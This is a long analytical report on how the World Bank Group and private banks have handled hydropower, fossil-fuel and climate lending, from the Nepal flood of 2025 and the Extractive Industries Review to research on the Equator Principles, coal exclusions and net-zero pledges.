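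One of these was Upper Trishuli-1, a 216-megawatt project costing about $650 million. Texas Public Radio's *Is Nepal's flood a harbinger of what's to come in the Himalayas?* (2026) puts the World Bank Group's loans and equity at about $300 million. According to SANDRP (2026), a South Asian group that campaigns on dams and rivers, the IFC also arranged the project's $453 million of debt and owns 15 per cent of the project company. The Nepali army estimated that the flood had trapped about 50 people inside the plant. Campaigners estimated that about 500 project personnel were missing, which may include workers in camps and on roads.

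Upper Trishuli-1 had been through the kind of checks that the Bank now requires. In International Rivers' *The 2026 Nepal Tragedy and the Urgent Need to Halt High-Risk Hydropower* (2026), a letter to the Bank's leaders, campaigners say they warned in 2017 about earthquakes, climate change and glacial lake outbursts, the floods that follow when a lake breaks through its natural dam. In 2018 the IFC judged the risk of outbursts in the basin to be low, and a separate climate assessment also rated the project's climate risks as low. The Bank says today that all its hydropower investments undergo a climate risk assessment, a requirement that Upper Trishuli-1 would have met.

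The Bank said that the 2018 assessment had reflected the evidence of the time and that the project had taken measures against floods and landslides (Hadid 2026, *Dams or death traps?*). Some scientists are sympathetic. In Hindustan Times' *Melting Glaciers and Monster Floods Threaten Nepal’s Big Bet on Hydropower*, the geoscientist Umesh Haritashya said that "geography and opportunity, not negligence" explained why the plants stood where they did, and that the hazard had outgrown the assumptions behind some of them. The campaigners had warned mainly about bursting lakes, but this flood began with a collapsing glacier, so a better study in 2018 might not have predicted it.

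The Bank's defence is much weaker for the years after 2018. Floods threatened a labour camp at the site in September 2024, and an outburst flood damaged the project in 2025. Independent experts working for the Asian Development Bank, another lender, reported that nobody had assessed the project's climate resilience, and called this a significant gap. According to the campaigners' letter, nobody had done so by the time of the 2025 flood. An assessment might have led the developer to move camps to higher ground or install better warnings, which protect workers from any large flood, even if it had not foreseen a glacier collapse.

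Some critics also blame the Bank for ignoring the combined effect of the 36 projects built or planned in the river basin. The IFC did study the whole basin, and Power Engineering International's *New IFC study assesses impact of Nepal hydropower project* quotes the IFC's hydropower lead, Pablo Cardinale, warning that efforts to reduce harm one project at a time "will likely fall short". The study recommended a forum of developers, lenders and regulators. This is close to the basin-wide planning that the commissioners wanted, but a forum cannot refuse a licence, and the campaigners say the study did not properly examine outburst floods or hazards across the Tibetan border. The claim that tunnel blasting helped cause the disaster is more doubtful. Dipak Gyawali, a Nepali hydropower engineer, told Hadid that blasting had almost no effect on the mountains.

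### A moratorium or safer dams

In October 2026, as the World Bank's shareholders met in Bangkok, International Rivers and 121 other groups, from 38 countries in all, called for a moratorium on the World Bank Group's financing of large and cascading hydropower projects (*After Nepal's deadliest flood, civil society calls on World Bank*, International Rivers, 2026). Cascading projects put several dams on one river. The groups want the moratorium to last until independent reviewers have examined every such project, under construction or proposed, and the risks in its river basin. The 1994 Manibeli Declaration contained much the same demand.

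The signatories also want the Group to exclude large dams in mountain valleys at risk from unstable slopes and melting ice, starting in the Himalayas and neighbouring ranges. They ask it to withhold all money for any large dam until the developer has finished all the safeguard plans and agreed emergency plans with local people. This would restore part of the commission's sequence, in which agreements come before money. For Nepal, they ask for grants and reparations that would not be used to rebuild the same plants in the same danger.

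The Bank does not appear to have published a reply. In a report on Nepal's economy six days before the date of the letter, it predicted that dam construction would continue in areas the flood had missed, though with higher insurance premiums and closer scrutiny from lenders. Although this was a forecast rather than a policy, it contained no hint of a moratorium.

Charles Kenny of the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, opposes the moratorium. In *Lessons from the Nepal Dam Disaster*, Kenny (2026) agrees that a response to the deaths is needed, but argues that it should not deny development opportunities to countries rich in hydropower. He wants the Bank to fix hydropower rather than abandon it. Briscoe made a similar argument against the retreat of the 1990s. The argument is strongest for countries with few other ways to produce reliable electricity.

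Super Trishuli, a 100-megawatt plant, came through the flood without major damage, and Reccessary reports that one of the project's surveyors credited its design. But the plant is about 100 kilometres downstream of one of the worst-hit towns, so the flood had probably lost much of its force by then. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that better engineering could protect a plant, or its workers, in the upper valley.

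The two sides are closer than their public positions imply. Kenny could accept an exclusion for the most dangerous valleys and still support dams elsewhere, and the campaigners' moratorium would end for projects that passed an independent review. The harder disagreement is about whether anyone can assess these risks well enough to approve a dam. If the hazards are changing faster than lenders can study them, as the Trishuli flood suggests, requiring more studies will not make the highest sites safe, and refusing to finance dams there is the better rule.

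A refusal by the World Bank Group to lend would not affect most of Nepal's dams. The industry estimates that the country has more than 210 hydropower projects under construction, and private investors have supplied much of the money. If the Group stopped lending for the riskiest sites, only Nepal's government could stop other investors from building there.

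## 2000 to 2026: the reviews of oil, gas and mining

At the World Bank's annual meetings in Prague in 2000, before the dam commission had reported, campaigners asked the Bank to stop supporting oil, gas and mining. Its president, James Wolfensohn, agreed to examine the Bank's role in these industries, which led to the Extractive Industries Review. Emil Salim, a former Indonesian environment minister, led the review from July 2001 and reported at the turn of 2003 to 2004. He recommended that the Bank stop financing oil production by 2008. The board rejected this recommendation in August 2004, but in 2017 the Bank announced that it would stop. The review is therefore a good case for asking whether a rejected recommendation can still change lending years later.

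The Bank supplied little of the industry's money, but its approval mattered to other investors. Lobe (2004), in *World Bank Board Disappoints NGOs*, put its lending for oil, gas and mining at about $1 billion a year over the previous decade. Beattie (2004), in *World Bank has problem finding common cause with EIR*, reported that the IFC was paying only a tenth of the cost of the Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan pipeline, which carries oil from the Caspian to Turkey's Mediterranean coast. But many export credit agencies would join such risky projects only if the Bank had approved them. As with dams, a refusal by the Bank could therefore deprive the industry of more money than the Bank itself would have provided.

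### One reviewer in place of twelve

Salim consulted many stakeholders but alone decided what his report would recommend, whereas the dam commissioners had to agree on theirs. He held regional workshops in Brazil, Hungary, Mozambique, Indonesia and Morocco, each after a public forum where local people could testify. His staff commissioned six research projects and visited four project sites. Ten advisers, including the chairman of the mining company Anglo American, commented on his drafts in 2003.

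Campaigners distrusted the review at first. Salim had served under Indonesia's dictator, Suharto, and a Bank official, Bernard Salome, ran the secretariat. One activist told Beattie that Salome had said his strategy was to "bury you in paper". Local groups walked out of the Indonesian workshop. Then someone leaked an early draft that was sympathetic to the industry, and Salome left. Robert Goodland, who was advising Salim and later criticised the Bank's treatment of the dam report, said Salome had to resign for giving the Bank's views an unfair advantage. Salome did not respond to Beattie's requests for comment, so this account lacks his side.

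The final report gave the campaigners most of what they wanted. Salim said working alone had let him follow his conscience, without the compromises that commissions usually require. Mark Moody-Stuart, the Anglo American chairman, thought an adviser who gives "extreme advice which will be rejected" is not doing the job. Even Goodland admitted that Salim's drafts kept changing position, apparently depending on who had lobbied him last.

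Moody-Stuart's argument had some merit, because nobody who disagreed with Salim had to sign the report. But all twelve dam commissioners signed their report, and the Bank still refused to adopt its guidelines. A negotiated text might have lost the campaigners' support without persuading the board.

### What Salim recommended

The Extractive Industries Review's *Striking a Better Balance* (2003) concluded that the World Bank could still have a role in oil, gas and mining under three conditions: governments and companies that used the revenue to help the poor, stronger environmental and social rules, and respect for human rights.

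Salim's condition on governance was mainly that improvements should come before investment. Suppose a company asks the IFC to help finance an oil field in a country that has just come out of a civil war and publishes no accounts of its oil income. Salim wanted the Bank to help the government publish and manage its revenue first, and the IFC to invest only when the country could withstand the risks of a large oil project. A lender could instead approve the field immediately and help the government improve its accounts while the oil is flowing.

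He proposed that companies should have to obtain free, prior and informed consent from all communities directly affected by a project, not only indigenous peoples, and that nobody should have to move against their will.

Salim's position on fossil fuels was less sweeping than press reports suggested. He noted that the Bank had not invested in new coal mines for several years and said that this "should continue", whereas Lobe wrote that the review had called for an immediate halt to support for coal projects. Salim also wanted the Bank to help countries update inefficient coal plants. He endorsed natural gas as a "bridging fuel" and supported new gas pipelines. He set a deadline only for oil production, and until 2008 the Bank could still make exceptions for poor countries with few alternatives.

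Salim also asked the Bank to increase its investment in renewable energy by about 20 per cent a year. At the time, fossil fuels made up 94 per cent of its energy portfolio and renewables 6 per cent. If the Bank had $940 million in fossil fuels and $60 million in renewables, five years of such growth would bring renewables to:

$60 million × 1.2⁵ = about $149 million

If fossil lending stayed the same, the renewable share would still be only about 14 per cent. The growth target alone would have changed the portfolio slowly, so the demand to end oil lending was much more important.

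The Bank's own evaluators had reached a milder conclusion in a parallel study, *Extractive Industries and Sustainable Development* (Liebenthal, Michelitsch and Tarazona, 2003). They found that the projects had mostly produced good economic and financial results, but that compliance with the safeguard rules "remains a challenge". They criticised the Bank for paying too little attention to resource-rich countries that were performing badly, many of which had negative growth in the 1990s. They recommended a better strategy and stricter implementation. Management was due to answer both studies together, so it could accept much of the criticism without agreeing to withdraw from oil.

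### Why the Bank kept lending

In January, IFC (2004) praised Salim's leadership but gave his work a modest status, describing it as a report on "stakeholder views". Within two weeks, a journalist had obtained the draft reply from the Bank's management. According to Reuters' *World Bank rejects call to leave oil, coal projects* (2004), managers argued that certain oil and coal projects, and their governance, could get worse if the Bank stayed away.

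The board approved management's position on 3 August 2004. Wolfensohn told reporters that 1.6 billion people in developing countries had no electricity and that 2.3 billion depended on biomass fuels that harmed their health. These figures are a good reason to finance power stations but a weaker reason to finance oil production for export, which brings electricity to poor households only if the government spends the revenue on supplying it.

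The argument about governance applies better to export projects, since another lender might have demanded less. But the argument assumes that the Bank's presence improved the results. An anonymous consultant to the review told Lobe that until recently the Bank had done almost nothing to study rigorously whether these industries reduced poverty.

Both borrowing and donor governments opposed the deadline for oil. Lobe reported strong reservations among developing countries, particularly those that depended on exports of oil, gas or minerals. Britain's development secretary, Hilary Benn, wrote to Salim that a "blanket prescription" to leave oil by 2008 was unhelpful. The day before the board met, the *U.S. Department of Treasury Statement Concerning the Extractive Industries Review* (2004) supported continued lending for oil and coal on a "highly selective basis", where the Bank's money would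 add something that other investors could not. By Briscoe's account, the American representative had pressed the Bank to be more accommodating in the dispute over dams, but Salim had no such help on oil.

IFC (2004) reported that board members expressed a wide range of views when they approved the response, and that management would refine some of the language. Management promised to report to the board every year and to increase lending for renewable energy and energy efficiency by about 20 per cent annually. Salim had proposed the same growth rate, but for renewable energy alone. According to Bretton Woods Project's *Bank board accepts status quo in oil and gas*, the response also weakened the language on indigenous peoples' rights over extraction on their land.

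Salim had more success with transparency. Environmental Defense (2004), an American campaign group that dismissed the Bank's response as "all talk and little action", acknowledged that the Bank would now require governments to disclose revenue from large extractive projects. The US Treasury had wanted to go further and make financial assistance depend on a system for independently auditing the revenue, and it noted that the United States had already promoted transparency at two G8 summits. The review may have helped, but the United States, the Bank's most powerful shareholder, already supported the recommendation.

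### The mining companies' own review

Large mining companies commissioned their own review, Mining, Minerals and Sustainable Development, which ran from 2000 to 2002, and were its main sponsors. The International Institute for Environment and Development carried out the review and wrote the report, but the companies decided how to respond, largely through a new trade body, the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM).

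By the time Salim reported, 15 leading companies had pledged to treat existing World Heritage sites as closed to mining. The pledge came from ICMM's talks with the conservation union IUCN, so the companies' review may not have caused it. Salim praised the pledge but wanted the Bank to stay out of all official protected areas and critical natural habitats. ICMM called his recommendations "costly, unproductive and unrealistic".

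The companies could adopt a pledge quickly because they did not first have to persuade a lender or a government. They could also choose one that restricted them little. The pledge to stay out of World Heritage sites left them free to mine most other places and gave no community a right to refuse a mine.

### The first five years

Management and the campaigners both assessed the Bank's progress in December 2005. The World Bank's *Implementation of the Management Response to the Extractive Industries Review* (2005) reported to the board on how far managers had carried out their own response, which had left out Salim's deadline for oil. The fourth such report covered fiscal 2008, according to the World Bank's *Implementation of the Management Response to the Extractive Industries Review*. Management kept its promise to report, but it judged itself by an easier standard than Salim had proposed.

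The campaigners called the first year disappointing. Bankwatch's *Extractive Industries Review Implementation* (2005), which drew on assessments by several groups, found that concerns about governance did not appear to influence which projects the Bank chose or when it approved them. It also found that the policies left much to staff discretion and that extractive projects were not working significantly better.

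The last complaint came too early to show much, since most projects under way in 2005 predated the board's decision. The finding on governance is more serious. Managers who wanted to postpone a new oil project in a badly governed country could have done so within a year. However, the groups had campaigned for all of Salim's report, so they were not neutral judges.

Salim had wanted the Bank's oil lending to end by 2008. In that fiscal year, the Bank provided $3,061 million for fossil fuels and increased its coal lending by 256 per cent, according to a report by the campaign group Oil Change International and its partners, which Bosshard cites in *World Bank*. The total does not show that lending tripled from the earlier $1 billion a year, because that figure covered extraction, including metal mining, rather than all support for fossil fuels.

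The balance within 2008 is more informative. New renewable sources such as wind, solar and small hydropower received $476 million, so the fossil share of fossil and new renewable lending was:

3,061 ÷ (3,061 + 476) = 87 per cent

Including the $1,007 million for large hydropower brings the share down to 67 per cent. If the original 94 per cent left out large hydropower, the Bank had moved only slightly towards renewables; if it included large hydropower, the Bank had moved further, but mostly by returning to large dams. Because lending for energy efficiency had risen sharply to $1,192 million, management could come closer to its promise on clean energy while support for new renewables stagnated. Five years after Salim's report, the Bank's lending showed no sign of a move away from fossil fuels.

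### Limits on coal, a consent rule and an end to oil production

The Bank adopted several of Salim's recommendations much later, though usually in a different form. Its 2013 limit on coal came almost ten years after his report. Anderl (2018) reports in *World Bank’s oil and gas policy* that the Bank adopted a consent rule for high-risk projects in 2016. At a climate summit in Paris in December 2017, the Bank announced that it would stop financing oil and gas production after 2019.

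UA.News' *Bessent urges World Bank to lift oil and gas funding ban* explains that, despite the exclusion, the Bank could still finance gas production in the poorest countries if this improved poor people's access to energy and fitted the country's commitments under the Paris climate agreement.

| Issue | Salim, 2003 | Board, 2004 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil production | End finance by 2008 | Keep lending selectively | Excluded after 2019 |
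| Gas | Support it as a bridging fuel | Keep lending | Production excluded after 2019, with an exception for the poorest countries |
| Coal | Keep out of new mines | Keep lending selectively | "Rare circumstances" only from 2013 |
| Consent | Required from directly affected communities | Weaker wording | Required from indigenous peoples in certain cases |
| Governance | Adequate government before any project | Revenue disclosure for large projects | Support for an international transparency scheme |

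The scheme in the last row is the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, in which companies publish what they pay governments and governments publish what they receive. Anderl thinks that, of all Salim's recommendations, the call for transparency has probably had the largest effect.

### Was this Salim's victory?

The Jakarta Post ran Anderl's article under a headline calling the 2017 decision Emil Salim's victory. But Anderl, who was researching the Bank's dealings with protest movements, argued that the victory would be real only if the IFC stopped supporting oil and gas indirectly through private banks.

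The decision resembled Salim's recommendation on oil, which he too had justified by climate change, but its details fit the climate politics of 2017 better than they fit his report. The Bank presented it at a climate summit, fourteen years after his report and nine years after his deadline, and linked it to the Paris Agreement of 2015. The exclusion also covered gas production, although Salim had wanted the Bank to promote gas. If managers had been carrying out his report, they would probably have exempted gas.

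Forbes Croatia's *Donald Trump pritišće Svjetsku banku da poveća ulaganja u naftu i plin*, which relays a Financial Times report, notes that several development banks had restricted fossil-fuel lending in recent years. Private banks were adopting coal exclusions too. Salim's review covered only the World Bank Group, so the other lenders' restrictions also make a shared cause more likely than the review's influence.

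Salim's report could still have made the decision easier. It gave campaigners a detailed proposal to keep pressing for, and Bank staff had already studied the arguments. This would fit Dubash's view that such processes spread norms, but confirming it would require the Bank's internal papers from 2017. Without them, the most likely reading is that Salim anticipated the decision but had little effect on its timing.

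He has a slightly stronger claim to credit for the consent rule, because Anderl reports that the recommendation remained among the most contested topics for more than ten years. But he shares that credit with the dam commission and indigenous movements, and the Bank's rule is narrower than he proposed.

The influence of the Bank's owners on the 2017 exclusion is easier to see than Salim's. The United States, the largest owner, had said that June that it would leave the Paris Agreement, while France's president, Emmanuel Macron, took part in the summit where the Bank announced the exclusion. European governments are therefore more likely to have encouraged it, which shows that the Bank could adopt a climate policy without leadership from Washington.

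### The same owners push for a reversal

At the UN climate conference in December 2023, the Bank's president, Ajay Banga, raised its target for climate-related projects from 35 to 45 per cent of annual financing (Devex, *World Bank chief Ajay Banga’s one-year climate report card*). After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration began pressing the Bank to lend more for fossil fuels.

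Banga launched a review of the Bank's energy policy at its 2025 spring meetings. In June the board voted to end a long-standing ban on financing nuclear power, according to a statement by campaign groups in Scoop's *The World Bank Is Making Bad Economic Decisions*. The process took only a few months, and neither that statement nor Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank energy strategy review considers reversing phaseout of support* (2025) mentions public hearings or an independent panel of the kind Salim's review had. The Bank can apparently end an exclusion with much less inquiry than campaigners needed to argue for one.

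The board discussed gas production at the same time, and American officials strongly supported financing it. But Banga told staff afterwards that the board had not agreed and would have to discuss it further, according to Forbes Croatia. The outcomes differed mainly because enough members would accept nuclear power, but too few would accept new gas fields. American pressure alone was not enough to remove an exclusion that other owners wanted to keep.

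In April 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the World Bank's 45 per cent climate finance target needed "jettisoning" because it distorted the Bank's decisions, according to Argus Media's *World Bank to drop climate finance targets* (2026). The Bank retired the target on 29 June. The Reuters reporter David Lawder attributed the decision to pressure from the Trump administration, whereas the Bank described it as a shift "from inputs to outcomes".

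The US Treasury had raised a similar objection to Bessent's in 2004, when it said it was less interested in how much money the Bank set aside for renewable energy than in the results. At that time, however, it wanted targets for results in addition to financial ones. In 2026 the Bank dropped the financial target and kept two measures of results: net greenhouse gas emissions and the number of people better protected against climate risks. Vinod Thomas, who once led the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, objected that this removed the binding financial commitment (Thomas (2026), in *The significance of the World Bank’s climate retreat*).

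The board asked the same evaluation group to assess the climate plan, but only as the Bank was retiring the target (World Bank, 2026). The group's findings can influence the next plan but came too late for this decision. The plan's expiry date may also have mattered. It was due to lapse on 30 June, according to World Resources Institute's *World Bank Extends Climate Change Action Plan* (2026), so its supporters needed a new decision to keep it, whereas the oil and gas exclusion would continue unless its opponents secured a decision to end it.

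The effect on lending will take time to appear. The Bank provided $48 billion in climate-related finance in fiscal 2026, according to WAM's *COP31* (2026), but it retired the target only a day before that year ended.

### Gas at Bangkok

At the World Bank's annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, Banga said the Bank would support gas "where appropriate", alongside renewable energy, hydropower, nuclear power and better grids. He argued that homes, factories and growing cities needed reliable, affordable power around the clock. According to The Big Shift Global's *Climate and energy crises bite in Bangkok* (2026), he dismissed wind and solar as a "top-up". The Big Shift Global campaigns against fossil-fuel finance, so its wording may not convey his full argument.

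He defended the Bank's gas investments in October 2023, before Trump's return (AFP, *World Bank chief defends its natural gas investments*, 2023), so his support for gas was not simply a concession to Trump. The Bank's finance for purely fossil energy projects also grew before Trump's return. It rose eightfold between 2022 and 2024, from only about $60 million to nearly $500 million, according to an analysis by the campaign group Recourse cited in the Scoop statement.

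The exclusion covers gas production but not transport or use, so some gas projects can still receive money. UA.News' *World Bank to support gas projects where appropriate*, which relays a report by Climate Home News, gives the example of $140 million to help Benin, Côte d'Ivoire and Togo import liquefied natural gas. It also says that the previous year was the first in which the Bank financed no oil project of any kind. Total fossil finance was below $1.5 billion in each year from 2023 to 2025, less than half the 2008 figure even before adjusting for inflation, while clean energy received just under $10 billion a year. The 2008 and recent fossil totals may not count the same things, but the Bank's energy finance has clearly shifted far away from fossil fuels since Salim found that they made up 94 per cent of its energy portfolio.

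Bessent also wanted the Bank to end its exclusion of upstream projects, meaning oil and gas exploration and production. He said the Bank "cannot credibly invoke country ownership while categorically excluding upstream projects" before anyone had assessed their merits (The Tribune's *US seeks end to World Bank's oil, gas financing restrictions* (2026)). His argument has some force for a poor country with its own gas and few other sources of reliable power, but the exclusion already makes an exception for such cases. For oil, he was asking the Bank to return to the selective lending that the board had chosen in 2004. The exclusion was still in force after the Bangkok meetings, sixteen months after the board had first failed to agree on gas. Because it is the Bank's own policy, the board could end it as quickly as it ended the nuclear ban if enough other shareholder governments changed their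 minds.

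## From 2003: the voluntary standards of private banks and their effect on loans

Commercial banks' pledges offer the closest available test of whether voluntary standards change lending. The World Bank is a single lender, but hundreds of commercial banks lend to the same industries, and often to the same companies, some under a standard and some without one, so researchers can compare their loans statistically. The pledges differ from sector reviews, however, because a bank writes its own or signs one that other banks drafted, usually without investigating the industry's record or giving affected communities a say.

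### How the Equator Principles work

Ten banks, including Citigroup and Barclays, adopted the Equator Principles in June 2003. According to *Banking on Responsibility*, an early account of the scheme, the Principles relied on the IFC's environmental and social safeguard policies rather than rules written by the banks, and applied to projects costing more than $50 million. The banks lowered the threshold to $10 million in 2006 and have updated the Principles as the IFC revised its standards. A sector review that changed the IFC's rules could therefore affect loans in which the World Bank Group had no part.

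Of the three risk grades, A is for projects that could do many kinds of serious harm, or irreversible harm, such as a dam that would displace thousands of people. Grade B is for limited, local and mostly reversible harm, and grade C is for little or none. Grade C projects need no further work. For grade A, and for grade B where the bank thinks it appropriate, the borrower must assess the harm, plan how to manage it, consult the people affected and give them a way to complain. In countries with strong laws and institutions, the bank mainly checks that the project meets local law. Elsewhere it applies the IFC's standards.

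Much of the checking depends on the bank. An independent consultant reviews grade A projects and some grade B projects, but the bank decides the grade, so a bank that wants a deal has a reason to choose B. Member banks must publish a yearly report on the projects they have graded. The association that runs the scheme can remove a bank that fails to report, but it does not inspect loans.

The scheme still had well over 100 members in 2024, when four of the largest American banks left. Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024), in *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles*, reported that all four would continue to be "informed" by the Principles. The banks left after changes to the group's governance and its rules for signatories, according to Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group*. This suggests that they objected more to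 the obligations of membership than to the standards. But they no longer have to report on how they apply the Principles.

### What signing did for the banks

Much of the research comparing signatories with other banks is about how the Principles affected the banks themselves. *Banking on the equator* (2007) found that signatories were significantly larger than other banks but otherwise similar. Shareholders did not react badly when a bank signed. The study concluded that banks used the Principles to signal responsible conduct.

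A later study by Eisenbach, Schiereck and colleagues (2014) was more positive. It found that signatories' share prices did better around the date of signing than movements in the wider market would have predicted. Signatories also gained a larger share of the project finance market, which would be surprising if the Principles had made them turn down many projects that other banks then financed.

*Environmental risk management and financial performance in the banking industry* found that signing the Principles was associated with more lending activity in developed countries and less in developing countries. It used a two-stage model to account for banks choosing whether to sign. The Principles may require more than local law does in developing countries, so banks that sign may lose some business there. Another possible explanation is that banks in those countries signed when their lending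 was already weakening, and the model did not fully correct for this.

Signing may also benefit borrowers. In *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices*, Amiram, Gavious and colleagues used the different dates at which the largest American banks signed to study the effect on loans. Commercial loans from signatories carried significantly lower interest margins, especially where the bank had more expertise in project finance and faced more competition. A cheaper loan gives a company a reason to accept the bank's conditions. But the study's results come from loans the banks made, so they cannot show which projects the banks refused.

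Comparisons between signatories and other banks may also miss part of the effect. Banks usually share large project loans, and *Self-regulation in sustainable finance* (2019) used the resulting networks of lenders to study which banks adopt the Principles. If one signatory in a group insists on an environmental plan, the plan applies to the whole project, including the part funded by banks that never signed. Signatories and other banks would then look alike even though the Principles had changed the project. To find that effect, researchers would have to compare projects rather than banks, and check what displaced families received in each.

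### Coal exclusions and net-zero pledges

Research on climate commitments comes closer to measuring changes in lending. Some banks have excluded particular kinds of coal finance. Others have promised to bring all their lending into line with net-zero emissions by 2050, meaning that removals must balance any remaining emissions. The main studies of the two kinds of commitment had opposite results.

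| | Coal exclusions | Net-zero pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Loans compared | Large loans and bonds of 486 coal companies worldwide, 2005 to 2021 | Nearly all euro-area banks' loans to euro-area companies from 2018, plus the banks' worldwide lending by sector |
| Who was compared | Banks with stricter and weaker exclusions, lending to the same company in the same year | Banks with and without a pledge, in targeted and other sectors |
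| Change in lending | Stricter banks lent less | No sign of a cut; a cut of more than 2.6 per cent in targeted sectors is unlikely |
| Replacement finance | Little from other banks, and a small rise in loans from non-banks | Borrowers had lost no credit that they needed to replace |

To compare banks' exclusions, Green and Vallee first measured how strict each one was. They collected 126 policy statements that 82 banks had issued between 2014 and 2021, and tested each against 14 hypothetical requests for financing. One was a request from an existing customer for a loan to build a new coal plant. A bank's score was the share of requests it would refuse under its policy. The Japanese bank MUFG excluded new coal power plants and scored 2 ÷ 14 = 0.14. Barclays scored 13 ÷ 14 = 0.93 once all the stages of its policy had taken effect.

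Most policies were strict only about new plants. In 2020, 73 per cent of the banks with a policy would have refused a new customer a project loan for a new coal power plant, but only 19 per cent would have refused a general loan to an existing customer that earned at least a fifth of its revenue from coal. A company with good banking relationships could therefore often borrow for the whole business instead of for one plant.

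Among banks with a policy, however, a one-standard-deviation increase in the policy's strictness was associated with a fall of 19 to 24 per cent in the bank's coal finance after 2015. The gap between strict and lax banks was widest in loans to companies that depended most on coal.

The effect on the companies is harder to size. Green and Vallee lowered their estimate of the fall in annual borrowing from 20 per cent in January 2024 to about 15 per cent in September. Even this may be too high. The fall came mainly from companies that borrowed nothing in some years, and the formula behind the estimate treats a year without borrowing as an enormous drop. In Green and Vallee's January figures, greater exposure to strict banks reduced the chance that a company borrowed at all in a given year by 3.2 percentage points, from about 57 to 54 per cent. If companies that did borrow raised the usual amounts,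 total borrowing would have fallen by about 6 per cent:

3.2 ÷ 57 = 5.6 per cent

The evidence on coal plants doesn't depend on that formula. After 2015, a plant whose owner was one standard deviation more exposed to strict banks was 41 per cent more likely to close in a given year. Before 2015, when few banks had exclusions, exposure did not predict closure.

When the American coal company CONSOL Energy renewed a $400 million credit line, nine lenders, including Citibank, Bank of America and JPMorgan, left, withdrawing about $280 million. Other lenders, mostly regional banks, replaced about half of that, so the line shrank to $260 million. Green and Vallee used the case as an illustration, and it may not be typical. But it shows how exclusion can reduce a company's credit even when other banks step in, since new lenders have to get to know the borrower and small banks may not be able to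 lend as much.

Sastry and colleagues studied net-zero pledges by members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a group supported by the United Nations. More than 138 banks, with over 40 per cent of the world's banking assets, had joined. Within 18 months of joining, a bank had to name its priority sectors and set emissions targets for 2030 or sooner. Deutsche Bank, for instance, set targets for oil and gas, power, transport and steel.

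The study compared three differences at once: before and after the pledge, members and other banks, and targeted sectors and the rest. Suppose that a member cuts its lending to steelmakers by 10 per cent and to shops by 4 per cent, while a bank outside the alliance cuts them by 9 and 3 per cent. The member can truthfully report a large cut in steel, but the effect of its pledge is zero:

(−10 − (−4)) − (−9 − (−3)) = 0

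The real comparison produced much the same result. The data were precise enough to show that members were unlikely to have cut lending by more than 2.6 per cent in targeted sectors, or by more than 4 per cent in mining, which here includes oil and gas. Members did not charge polluting companies higher interest or expand their project loans for renewable power faster than other banks. Sastry and colleagues also found that companies that borrowed from members were no more likely to set climate targets or cut their emissions, although many banks say they would rather persuade polluting customers to change than abandon them.

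These results contradict the findings on coal less directly than they seem to. Suppose coal makes up 5 per cent of a bank's lending to the mining sector and the bank halves its coal lending. Its total mining lending then falls by only 2.5 per cent, a drop too small for the study to rule out. The bank's coal exclusion could therefore have worked even if its net-zero pledge had no effect.

### Precision or selection

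The most obvious reason the results differ is that staff can apply an exclusion to a single loan. If a company asks for money to build a coal plant and the bank's policy forbids such loans, the credit officer must refuse or ask for an exception. Campaigners can later look up who financed the plant. No single loan breaks a net-zero pledge, so under one the same officer can approve the loan and expect other parts of the portfolio, or the borrower's own plans, to reduce emissions before 2030. The alliance also relied on members to report their own progress.

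Green and Vallee argue that commitments must be precise, verifiable and based on a clear way of affecting the borrower. They also tested whether broad pledges could explain their results, because some of the coal companies' banks had joined the Science Based Targets initiative, a wider programme of climate commitments. Accounting for this barely changed the estimated effect of the coal exclusions. This test is better evidence than a comparison between the two studies, which differ in industry, region and period as well as in the kind of pledge.

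Even a precise policy may fail to change lending, however. The American exclusions on mountaintop coal mining were narrower than most coal policies, yet *Can Banks Save Mountains?* found no meaningful change in average lending. Green and Vallee attribute this to the banks' apparent failure to follow their own policies. The coal industry was also an unusually good target for exclusions, because it relies heavily on debt and its lenders are hard to replace. The same wording might achieve much less in an industry that can pay for expansion from its profits.

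Alternatively, banks may exclude businesses they already planned to leave. Wells Fargo's policy seems to be a partial example. According to the policy, output from mountaintop mines fell by more than 70 per cent between 2008 and 2016, much faster than American coal production as a whole. By then, the bank lost little business by refusing to lend to mountaintop mining companies. It could still support existing customers in other kinds of coal mining "in some circumstances".

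For coal policies in general, the evidence against this explanation is fairly good. Larger banks and European banks adopted stricter exclusions, but banks that had little coal business, or whose coal business was shrinking, did not. Before 2014, companies that later lost access to strict banks borrowed no less than others.

There is still reason for doubt, because borrowing may have begun to fall in 2014, before the Paris agreement and before most banks had announced an exclusion. Green and Vallee suggest that banks sometimes changed their lending first and published the policy afterwards. In that case, the decision to leave coal reduced lending, and the published policy may have added little. Five banks also account for 88 per cent of the weight in the main estimate, so private plans at a few institutions could greatly affect it. Such plans do not appear in lending data, and the banks' internal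 papers are not public.

Selection is less of a problem for the finding that net-zero pledges had no effect. The banks that joined the alliance set targets in sectors where they already lent heavily. If they had joined because they planned to leave those sectors, their lending there should have fallen faster than other banks' lending, and it did not. Selection could have hidden a real effect only if, without the pledges, members would have increased their lending in those sectors faster than other banks. The study also covered less than three years of lending after the alliance began in 2021, so it could have missed a slow effect.

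Joining the pledge substantially improved banks' sustainability ratings from MSCI, a company that scores firms for investors. A bank could therefore benefit from joining without changing its loans.

### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

In 2022, the year after the alliance began, JPMorgan, Bank of America and other banks threatened to leave over stricter enforcement of targets, according to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*. The alliance kept them by assuring its members that they would face no additional requirements.

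The alliance's six largest American members left after Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, and Canadian and Japanese banks followed. Sustainable Investor's *Banking on Climate Action* reported that the remaining members voted in 2025 to relax the alliance's rule on matching the Paris agreement, but banks continued to leave. On 27 August the steering group paused the alliance's activities and asked members to vote on replacing the membership organisation with published guidance (UNEP FI, 2025). The members agreed, and the alliance, which had nearly 150 members at its peak according to Terra Daily, closed in early October. Banks can still use its guidance on setting targets, and ESG Dive (2025) reported that members had asked for six to twelve months of work on what should follow.

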